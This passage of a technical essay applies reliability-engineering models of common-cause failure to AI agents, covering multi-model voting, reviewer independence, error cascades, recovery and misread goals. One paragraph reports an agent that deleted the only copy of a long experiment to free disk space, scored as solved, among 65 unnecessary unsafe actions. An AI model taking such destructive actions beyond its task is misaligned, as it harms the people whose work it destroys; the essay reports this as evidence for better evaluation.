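Chen also tested whether correlations between pairs of models could predict the all-wrong rate. A one-factor Gaussian copula, the hidden-factor model described earlier, predicted 0.021 from the average correlation, and a version with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 0.023. Those rates correspond to about seven or eight of the 330 problems, but all the models were wrong on 17. The copula was accurate for pairs by construction, but its predictions fell further below the measured rate as the group grew. Chen attributes this to some problems being hard for every model, which is what the common-shock model describes.

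The size of the gap depends on which correlation the analyst uses. The copula takes the correlation between the hidden quantities that determine success, which was 0.78. Phi, the ordinary correlation between answers scored as right or wrong, was 0.53. With phi as its input, the copula would have predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.0016, exaggerating the gap from 2.5-fold to 32-fold. Chen acknowledges making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

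Seventeen problems are not many. The 95 per cent interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 0.030 to 0.081, and the 90 per cent interval for the 2.5-fold gap runs from 1.7 to 3.4. A few faulty answer keys, or right answers in a form that the grading program rejected, would change the picture noticeably. The counts on other kinds of question are smaller still:

| Questions | Models | All wrong | Best single model | Ceiling for selection |
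|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

The ceiling of 100 per cent for science is misleading, because if 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right, but nobody would know which. Chen put 79 of the science questions to the models again without the options, and a panel of five language models graded the answers. On ten of the 79, no model was right. An agent's steps are usually open-ended, so the multiple-choice result is weak evidence about them.

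Selecting the right answer was difficult in practice. On an easier mix of questions, a router trained to choose among 15 models scored 90.6 per cent, compared with 90.1 for the best single model. A language model used as the router sent every question to the best model, so it gained nothing. Chen also tried a majority vote in every possible group of three from the 15 models. On the harder of two question sets, the vote scored on average 10 points below the best model in the group, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

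When the models had similar accuracy, voting among three different models beat voting among three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points, depending on how Chen divided the samples.

### A vote among three models on chemical hazards

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied a beta factor to an actual vote. Their system looks up a chemical substance on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns the official codes for its hazards. They tested only the last stage, in which a model reads images of the page, by giving three models the same saved pages. A code went into the result if most of the models reported it, and the result counted as correct only if the whole set of codes matched the official record.

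Nine substances, ten repetitions and three models made 270 calls, of which the team excluded three because of server errors.

| | Failures | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 0.036 to 0.062 |
| Vote, measured | 1 of 90 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

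The estimates assume that 80 per cent of real requests concern substances with two or more hazard codes. Each range shows how much the estimate depends on starting assumptions but doesn't include sampling error. The vote was much better than the two weaker models but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. A team that knew which model was best would have gained nothing measurable from adding the other two.

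To allow for shared causes, Tunctürk and colleagues attributed a fraction of the best model's failures to a cause that defeats all three models and treated the rest as independent. Raising that fraction from 0 to 1 moved the upper estimate for the vote only from 0.062 to 0.072. This small increase offers limited reassurance because it follows largely from how the calculation is set up. A cause that defeats all three models can't occur more often than the best model fails, and GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed.

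A vote among three models can also fail through a cause that affects only two of them, which this beta factor leaves out. On substances with several codes, Gemini failed in 10 per cent of calls and Qwen in 43 per cent. If they failed independently, both would fail in about 4 per cent of cases. If Gemini failed only when Qwen did, both would fail in 10 per cent, and the vote would fail whenever they made the same error. In the data, the two never failed together. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's from three, so Tunctürk and colleagues treat the lack of overlap as weak evidence. For questions like this, the study effectively has closer to nine observations than 267.

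The voter can fail as well. If it does so with probability v, and Φ is the probability that too many models fail, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)Φ

so v is another floor that extra models cannot lower. With v = 0.05, the calculated failure probability rises to between 0.083 and 0.108, about the same as for Gemini alone. The one failure in the measured votes arose in a similar way. A server error removed Gemini's answer, the rule then required the remaining two models to agree, and one of them had left out a code. The calculation had not included that fallback rule.

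### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, make a much stronger claim for voting. Their system divides a task into small actions, collects five answers to each from several models, and collects up to eight more if the vote is close. They report that this allows models with a 5 per cent error rate to reach 3.4 errors per million actions, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing. They also claim that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 between errors.

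That tolerance cannot be right, since agents with a correlation of 0.99 almost always fail together and a vote among them is little better than one answer. The mistake is in the algebra. Patel and colleagues assume that the agents share a single outcome in a fraction ρ of cases and err independently in the rest. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the same mixture in a theoretical study of voting. If q is one agent's error rate and V is the vote's error rate under independence, then

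error rate of the vote = (1 − ρ)V + ρq

To meet a target T, the correlation can be at most

ρ = (T − V)/(q − V)

The paper instead gives (q − T)/(q − V), the share of cases in which the agents must be independent. The right answer is 1 minus this, the share in which they may fail together.

For 13 agents with q = 0.05, V is about one in a million, so the largest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005. The paper's example uses 11 agents, which would miss the target even with no correlation because their V is 5.8 per million.

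| Correlation | Errors per million with 13 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 501 |
| 0.08 | 4,001 |
| 0.42 | 21,001 |
| 0.99 | 49,500 |
| One agent, no vote | 50,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 puts the error rate at about 150 times the target. The paper reports a correlation of 0.42 between answers from one model and 0.08 between models from different families. Even the lower correlation implies an error rate of 0.4 per cent. Because the correlation is close to the beta factor (β) when failures are rare, meeting the target requires a β of no more than 0.00005. The lowest value that the IEC 61508 checklist allows for safety equipment is 100 times higher.

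For a given correlation, the vote can fail more often than it does under the mixture. Suppose that in 2.3 per cent of cases some cause makes exactly seven of the 13 agents give the same wrong answer, and that in all other cases at most one agent is wrong. If each agent has an error rate of 5 per cent, the correlation is still 0.08, but the vote fails in 2.3 per cent of cases instead of 0.4 per cent. The system itself could fail in a similar way, because it drew its 13 answers from three models, and a flaw shared by two of them could produce a wrong majority.

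The reported error rates also appear to be calculated rather than measured. According to the paper's appendix, they follow directly from the formula for independent errors, and the paper doesn't say how many actions were graded. Demonstrating a rate below 3.4 per million by counting would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error. The published figures don't quite match the formula. For 13 agents, the formula gives 1.0 per million, while the published 3.4 is the target.

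Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors that all the agents share. In their tests, voting failed only when a task was ambiguous or needed specialised knowledge that no agent had. These cases correspond to the misread goal and the missing skill, the causes that set the minimum failure rate.

### Choosing a defence by the coupling it removes

More attempts cannot lower the floor on the failure rate, so a team has to remove some of the causes of failure that the attempts share. Suppose ambiguous wording defeats every attempt in 4 per cent of tasks, a missing skill in 3 per cent and an outdated document in 2 per cent, each independently of the others. The floor is then 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 8.7 per cent. A defence against just one of these causes could at best lower the floor to 4.9 per cent by removing the ambiguity, 5.9 per cent by supplying the skill or 6.9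 per cent by replacing the document.

| Defence | Coupling it removes | What may still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | One model's gaps in skill and habits of interpretation | The request, the evidence, the tools, and problems that are hard for every model |
| Separately gathered evidence | Reliance on one document or measurement | The reading of the request, and any common origin of the sources |
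| An independent restatement of the goal | The first agent's reading of the request | Ambiguous wording, and the same model's habits |
| A deterministic test | A language model's judgement | The specification behind the test, and the data it reads |
| A human check | The model, and often the misreading | The evidence on display, and problems that are hard for everyone |

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the beta factor to rate how independent a reviewer is. Here β is the share of a reviewer's misses that come from a cause which also misled the system under review. They assign 0.90 to a reviewer with the same model and tools, 0.70 to one with a different version of the model, and 0.46 to one with a different vendor's model and different tools. A reviewer that shares no trained component with the system gets 0.05. If the system and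 the reviewer each miss 10 per cent of faults, reviewers at these four levels would catch about 10, 29, 51 and 86 per cent of the faults that the system missed. A fully independent reviewer would catch 90 per cent.

The ordering is plausible, but Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values rather than measuring them. The 0.46 comes from a reported result in which nine language-model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the 0.05 from the safety standard for electronics.

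Changing the **model** can reduce the overlap in failures, but it doesn't eliminate it. Across 15 models on Chen's two sets of questions, phi averaged 0.53 and 0.40 for pairs from the same provider, and 0.46 and 0.38 for pairs from different providers. In the handoff experiment described earlier, using a second model also reduced the overlap, but most of it remained. A second model is most useful if it has a skill the first lacks, which the team can check on tasks that need that skill.

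**Separate evidence** matters when the agents' reasoning is sound but their source is wrong, as with the faulty monitoring service in He and Yu's example. The sources must also have separate origins, or one fault can still mislead every agent.

To get an **independent restatement of the goal**, the team gives the original request to a second agent that hasn't seen the first agent's notes and asks it what the request means. If the two readings differ, the team clarifies the request before any work begins. This works well for wording that the model reads differently from run to run. If each agent misreads a request half the time, they disagree in 50 per cent of cases and share the misreading in 25 per cent. At a misreading rate of 95 per cent, they disagree in fewer than 10 per cent and share the misreading in 90 per cent. Only someone who knows what the team meant can catch most of these shared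 misreadings.

A **deterministic test** is a program that gives the same verdict on the same output every time, without using a language model. For the export feature, a team member could put ten known rows on the screen and write a test that the downloaded file contains exactly those ten. The test would fail an export of the whole table no matter how many agents agreed on it. It wouldn't catch a wrong date format unless someone had included a check for it. Ghanem and Al-Bander also point out that a checker that reads its data through the same connection as the agent is affected by the same connection faults.

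A **human check** is expensive, so teams often reserve it for cases where the agents disagree, but a shared cause tends to make them agree. In the earlier example with c = 0.04 and q_I = 0.3, suppose that the shared cause always produces the same wrong answer and other errors never match. Three attempts then agree in 37 per cent of tasks, and 11 per cent of those unanimous answers are wrong. With five attempts, the share that is wrong rises to 20 per cent, because five right answers in a row are less common than three, while the shared cause still makes every attempt agree. A team that sends only split votes to a person would never see these failures, so it should also have someone check a random sample of the unanimous answers. In the three-attempt case, a sample of 30 would contain about three errors.

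## Where the engineering models stop fitting AI runs

Common-cause models rely on facts about equipment, such as that a failed pump stays failed until someone repairs it and that every analyst counts it as one pump. An AI agent, however, can undo its own mistakes or build on them, and two analysts may divide the same run into 20 steps or 40. Each of these differences biases the models, often in a predictable direction.

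### Errors that spread to later steps

The beta factor and the shock models do not account for the order of steps. But in a run, step 7 starts from what steps 1 to 6 produced, so an early error can start a cascade of later ones.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make it worse at later steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

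Accuracy might fall simply because the conversation gets longer. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect with an error-free history but still got worse as the errors increased. Harder tasks can't explain the result, because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

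This effect of earlier errors disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most current agents use models of this kind, but the problem may not be solved.

Tests on newer models suggest otherwise, at least when the earlier error concerns the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution, told them to check it, and asked for a new one. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5 to 81.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2 to 90.4. Qwen3-32B dropped from 54.8 to 31.3, and GPT-OSS-20B from 51.9 to 18.8. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. The stronger models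 lost little, and on another competition's problems neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro lost more than a point from one draft. However, these tests used single questions, and an agent's run contains many more chances to build on a mistake.

*Pigeonholing* (2026), a study of misleading earlier turns, supports the same conclusion. It compared how often models solved spatial-reasoning problems with and without two earlier wrong turns. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, but 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low correlation means that success on a problem without the errors is a poor predictor of success with them.

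The best evidence from real agent runs is observational. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, by agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a right step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. A cascade would produce this pattern, but so would a missing skill or a hard task that causes errors at several steps in a row.

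Success rates alone cannot settle which it is. Suppose that each step's chance of failure depends only on whether the previous step failed, with the software-engineering rates. In the long run, 0.03/(0.03 + 0.596), or 4.8 per cent, of steps fail. If the first step also fails at that rate, a run of N steps is entirely right with probability

0.952 × 0.97ᴺ⁻¹

A beta-factor model with q = 0.048 and β = 0.39 gives exactly the same success rate at every length. The two models differ in everything else that matters for diagnosis:

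| | Cascade | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps right | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Step 2 wrong, if step 1 is wrong | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Step 20 wrong, if step 1 is wrong | 4.8% | 40.4% |
| All 20 steps wrong | about 2 in a billion | 1.8% |

A team that fits β to its success rates could therefore predict new rates perfectly and still spend months looking for a shared cause that doesn't exist.

The distance between errors is more informative. *ReCAPA* (2026) defines an *error propagation rate* as the increase in the chance of an error k steps after the first one, compared with matched runs that had no error. In the cascade above, the rate is 0.37 after one step, 0.05 after three and 0.007 after five. It would not fall with distance if one cause spoiled the whole run, or if the agent wrote a wrong assumption into its notes at step 3 and kept using it. To distinguish a cascade that spreads through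 the notes from a misreading present at the start, the team has to correct the first error and rerun the rest.

The chain rule can predict success even when failures cascade, because it uses only the success rate at each step among runs that have not yet failed. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports such rates for tasks with six segments. Among runs that reached a segment, the typical share that passed it was 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.74 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Multiplied over six segments, these rates give predicted success rates of about 46 and 16 per cent, close to the 47 and 16 per cent of runs that passed all six.

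Preventing the spread is harder. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing models only the most recent turns, which works because a running total needs no older history. The coding agent can't drop the request as easily, but it can make a second attempt in a fresh context that omits the failed one. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, accuracy declined, but a majority vote among separate answers improved it.

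### Errors that the agent repairs

A series system fails as soon as one part does, but an agent can repair an error and still succeed. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9 per cent of the successful runs it examined, so treating every error as fatal would have wrongly counted those runs as failures.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes recovery with three states. A run is *clean*, *contaminated* by an error that the agent could still repair, or *failed* beyond repair. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. If C and X are the current probabilities of being clean and contaminated, the next ones are

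C′ = (1 − q)C + rX

X′ = qC + (1 − r − b)X

The paper's illustration sets q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and compares r = 0 with r = 0.25. After one step, C is 0.97 and X is 0.03 in both cases. After two steps without recovery, C is 0.97², or 0.941. With recovery, it is 0.941 + 0.25 × 0.03, or 0.948. The difference is tiny at first, but it accumulates:

| | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
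| 20 steps, r = 0 | 0.544 | 0.278 | 0.178 |
| 20 steps, r = 0.25 | 0.840 | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| 100 steps, r = 0 | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.890 |
| 100 steps, r = 0.25 | 0.580 | 0.059 | 0.361 |

If the agent cannot recover, every error ruins the run if the run goes on long enough. When recovery is possible, a contaminated run has probability b/(b + r) of failing before the agent repairs it, which is 0.05/0.30, or one in six. If the team accepts only a correct feature, the clean column is the success rate.

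Ignoring recovery makes the success rate look too low and the dependence too high. Suppose a team tests steps from clean starting points and finds that 3 per cent fail. Multiplying the step success rates predicts that 4.8 per cent of 100-step runs will succeed, but 58 per cent end clean. The beta-factor formula fits that result only if β is 0.83, although no two steps in the model share a cause of failure. The team would then greatly underestimate how much retries help.

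These values of q, b and r are invented, and measured recovery varies widely. After a first mistake, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied solved the task in 72 per cent of software-engineering runs but only 19 per cent of computer-use runs. If recovery and permanent failure were the only possible endings, r would be about 2.6 times b for software engineering and a quarter of b for computer use. The software-engineering agents were no better at noticing mistakes on their own. They overlooked the error in 76 per cent of cases, but failing tests and error messages revealed errors they had missed. A team that measured r on tasks with good tests therefore shouldn't apply it to tasks without them.

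Detecting an error doesn't guarantee a repair either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a deviation in 29 of them, but no response fully removed it. The usual response was a new plan that kept the false belief behind the old one. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan, brief or stopping rule that the agents would have followed again. A language model made these judgements, and no human checked them. The sample contains only failures, so it shows how recovery goes wrong but can't give a value for r.

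A team that wants to use the three-state model should record when each error enters and when the agent removes it. To estimate r, the team needs to know only at which steps a run was contaminated and at which of those steps the agent made a repair. It should probably estimate r separately for errors that a test can reveal and errors that nothing in the environment would reveal.

### Right steps toward the wrong goal

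So far, a step has counted as right only if it does what the team wanted. An automatic checker rarely has information about what the team wanted, so it may pass every step of a run that exports a whole table, even if the team did not want the whole table exported.

Suppose the agent misreads the goal in 10 per cent of runs and makes an independent slip on 1 per cent of steps. The checker detects every slip but no misreadings. In its results, steps appear to fail independently 1 per cent of the time, so the estimated β is zero. The predicted success rate for 20 steps is 0.818, but the real rate is 0.9 × 0.818, or 0.736. If the agent gets three attempts and only one must succeed, the predicted chance that all three fail is 0.6 per cent. If the misreading recurs on every attempt, the real chance is 10.5 per cent.

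Fitting β to the whole-run success rate gives a different wrong answer. That rate is below the product of the step success rates, so the formula gives a β of about −0.56, which is impossible because a shared cause can't have a negative probability. A negative β is a sign that something is wrong with the step checks.

Some of the evidence that agents solve the wrong problem without noticing is fairly direct. In ten of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, all from the CaptainAgent system, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task description, so the agents that did the work never saw the real question. A verifier given the same description could approve a good answer to the wrong question. More generally, in 84 per cent of the failed software-engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the last step looked correct on its own.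 They also found no single decisive mistake in about 43 per cent of failed runs, although those failures may have many causes besides a misread goal.

The repair is to give the goal its own basic event, G, in the fault tree and judge it from the final result. The top event is then

G + (at least one uncorrected step failure)

and someone who knows what the team meant has to decide whether G occurred. The team can estimate its probability from runs in which every step check passed. If 818 of 1,000 runs pass all the checks, and 82 of those deliver the wrong feature, G has a probability of about 0.10. This assumes that misreadings are no more common in runs with slips, and that the step checks catch everything else.

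The final judgement should also cover whether the agent did anything it was not supposed to do. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment. It finished the task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task.

### Skills that are missing on every attempt

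Shock models treat a shared cause as a random event, but a missing skill is a fixed property of an AI model and a task. An agent that can't operate the background job system will probably fail at it again five minutes later, while tasks that don't need the skill are unaffected.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* shows how many tasks a group of models may all fail. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 47 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44 per cent. Of the 90 tasks that all six attempted, 29 were not passed by any of them. Choosing the best result for each task would have solved at most 61, or 68 per cent. Some of the 29 may have faulty graders or just be very hard, but the failures clearly weren't spread at random across tasks.

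An average β hides differences between tasks. Suppose 20 per cent of tasks need a skill the AI lacks, which makes every step fail, and slips spoil 1 per cent of steps in the other tasks. The average 20-step success rate is 65 per cent, but tasks that don't need the skill succeed 82 per cent of the time and the rest always fail. The step failure rate is 0.208 and β is 0.96. If half of next month's tasks need the skill, the true success rate will be 41 per cent. Updating the step failure rate but keeping β at 0.96 would give 24 per cent, because a fixed β raises the slip rate in proportion to failures from the missing skill.

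A *mixture* over tasks avoids the problem. If a share wⱼ of tasks has slip rate qⱼ per step and overall failure rate fⱼ per attempt, then

P(N steps all right) = sum of wⱼ(1 − qⱼ)ᴺ

P(k attempts all fail) = sum of wⱼfⱼᵏ

Both formulas assume that steps and fresh attempts fail independently within each type of task. When the task mix changes, the team changes only the w's.

The mixture still needs the right data. Khanal and colleagues cite a result for GPT-4o, an older model, which succeeded on 61 per cent of attempts at a set of retail tasks and on all eight attempts 25 per cent of the time. Independent attempts would all succeed only 2 per cent of the time, so the tasks must differ. Two quite different mixtures reproduce both figures:

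| | No impossible tasks | Some impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 25% of tasks | 23% of tasks |
| Sometimes succeeds | 75%, at a rate of 0.48 | 57%, at a rate of 0.67 |
| Never succeeds | none | 20% of tasks |
| One attempt succeeds | 61% | 61% |
| All eight succeed | 25% | 25% |
| All eight fail | 0.4% | 20% |

Consistency scores of this kind describe the easier tasks. To find out what retries can achieve, the team needs the number of successes on each task. For an unsolved task, it should then give the job system the missing skill, perhaps as written instructions, and see whether the next attempt succeeds.

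### Steps whose number depends on who counts

The number of pumps in a reactor is fixed throughout an analysis, but the number of steps in an AI run can be a result of errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into a run of 80.

Agents also differ in how many steps they take to reach the same result. On tasks that involve rebuilding software, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 37 steps in the runs it solved and GPT-5.6 Sol took 67. In the first 40 steps of longer runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, one in 37 steps and the other in 67. If steps fail independently, the first agent has a failure rate of 1.9 per cent per step and the second 1.0 per cent.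 The second agent therefore looks nearly twice as reliable per step, although both complete the task equally often.

How the analyst divides a run into steps matters even when the agent's behaviour is fixed. In the earlier example, the agent misreads the goal in 2 per cent of runs and has a 1 per cent chance of slipping on each of 20 steps. One analyst might split every step into two equal halves, while another might merge the steps into pairs. To keep the agent's behaviour the same, the chance of at least one slip in two half-steps must still be 1 per cent, so each half-step has a slip rate of 1 − √0.99, or about 0.5 per cent.

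| | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a misreading (c) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Step failure rate (q) | 0.0395 | 0.0298 | 0.0249 |
| Fitted β | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Independence product | 0.668 | 0.546 | 0.365 |
| Actual success rate | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.802 |

β rises from 0.67 to 0.80 because the slips are spread over more steps while the misreading still reaches all of them. An analyst who took β = 0.67 from the 20-step version and used it with the 40-step failure rate would predict a success rate of 0.70 instead of 0.80. The gap between the independence product and the actual success rate also grows, so a large gap can reflect fine division as much as strong dependence.

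The failure rate per step also depends on what each step contains. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same Qwen3 models as Sinha and colleagues but asked them to keep a simple counter. The models could add 1 reliably over many turns but failed to keep the running total, because each turn of that task needed a lookup and a two-digit addition. In another test, Sinha and colleagues let models add many numbers in a single turn, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. An analyst could count that turn as one step or as 2,176, and a per-step failure rate means little until they have chosen.

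A team can reduce the problem if, before looking at any runs, it defines steps as requirements that the result must meet, such as "dates appear in the user's format". Repeated commands then don't count as extra steps. The team should also report c, the probability per run, rather than β. c and the actual success rate are the only quantities in the table that don't depend on how finely the analyst divides the work. A β copied from another team can't be interpreted without that team's list of steps.

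### Agents that change before the failures add up

The current American common-cause parameters for reactors draw on 15 years of records. An AI team may replace its model several times in one year, and change its prompts and tools even more often. If a shared cause appears once in 200 runs, measuring its probability to within about 20 per cent takes 5,000 runs. A team that records 100 runs a week would need nearly a year to collect them, and by then the early runs will probably have come from a different agent.

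The same model can have different failure rates on different mixes of tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), published in July, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 46 tasks, or 15.2 per cent. On the 77 tasks in the October version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, it solved 32, or 41.6 per cent. The two sets aren't comparable, which makes it hard to apply a failure rate from one to the other.

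The agent may not have caused some of the recorded failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a scan of 58 runs of one system in a public collection. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Such failures could disappear with the next software update, so including them in β for the next model would be a mistake.

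Reliability engineers have never had enough data either, so they borrow ratios from other plants. A rough estimate from old records may still be better than assuming that failures are independent, especially for redundant parts.

O’Connor and Mosleh also show how to borrow more selectively. Their *partial alpha-factor model* divides failures by cause and counts a cause as shared only if the components have the relevant coupling. In an invented example, 15 per cent of pump failures come from installation procedures, 35 per cent from maintenance and 50 per cent from the environment. These causes spread to a second pump in 0.7, 3 and 5.69 per cent of cases. Two pumps with the same maintenance team and location, but different installation procedures, have a joint-failure fraction of

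0.35 × 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.0569 = 0.039

For two pumps that share only an installation procedure, it is 0.15 × 0.007, or about 0.001.

An AI team could use the same idea when it changes models. Ambiguous requests and outdated documents remain, so the team can still use their frequency in the old records, although the new model may handle them better. Missing skills and habits of interpretation come from the model, so the team should measure those again. O'Connor and Mosleh acknowledge that dividing the data by cause makes estimation harder when there are few events, and that their model has most of the problems of other ratio models.

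A team can also give old runs less weight than new ones. In the Bayesian version of O'Connor and Mosleh's method, earlier evidence acts like extra events added to the new count. Suppose the previous version of the agent misread 12 requests in 600 runs, and the new one has misread none in 50. If the team gives each old run a fifth of the weight of a new one, the estimated misreading rate is (2.4 + 0)/(120 + 50), or 1.4 per cent. The new runs alone would give an estimate of zero, with an upper limit of about 6 per cent. The one-fifth weight is a judgement, so the team should check how much the estimate changes with other weights.

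The engineers' reply is weakest in explaining why borrowing failure data from older records works. A valve in 2020 sticks for much the same reasons as a valve of the same design in 2006, and analysts can use decades of experience to judge which records are comparable. Nobody has shown that shared-failure rates carry over from one language model to the next. But a team can rerun a fixed set of tasks whenever the model changes, which no reactor operator can do with a plant. Rerunning the tasks seems a better use of effort than refining a ratio from old runs, at least for causes common enough to appear in a few hundred attempts. For rarer causes, the team has to report a wide range for the failure rate.

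### The direction of each bias

| Assumption | How an agent's run breaks it | Direction of the bias | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order doesn't matter | One error makes the next more likely | Overstates joint failures of distant steps; clean-run success may still fit | Use success rates from runs that are still clean; correct the first error and rerun |
| A failed step fails the task | The agent repairs some errors | Understates success and overstates β | Add a contaminated state and measure recovery |
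| Step checks cover the goal | Steps are right for a misread goal | Overstates success and makes β zero or negative | Give the goal its own event and judge it at the end |
| Shared causes strike at random | A missing skill recurs on every attempt | Overstates the value of retries | Use a mixture over tasks |
| The parts are fixed | Agents and analysts divide work differently | Either direction; finer division raises β | Fix the requirements first and report c per run |
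| Old records describe the present system | Models, prompts and tasks change | Either direction | Rerun a fixed task set, and borrow old data by cause and at reduced weight |
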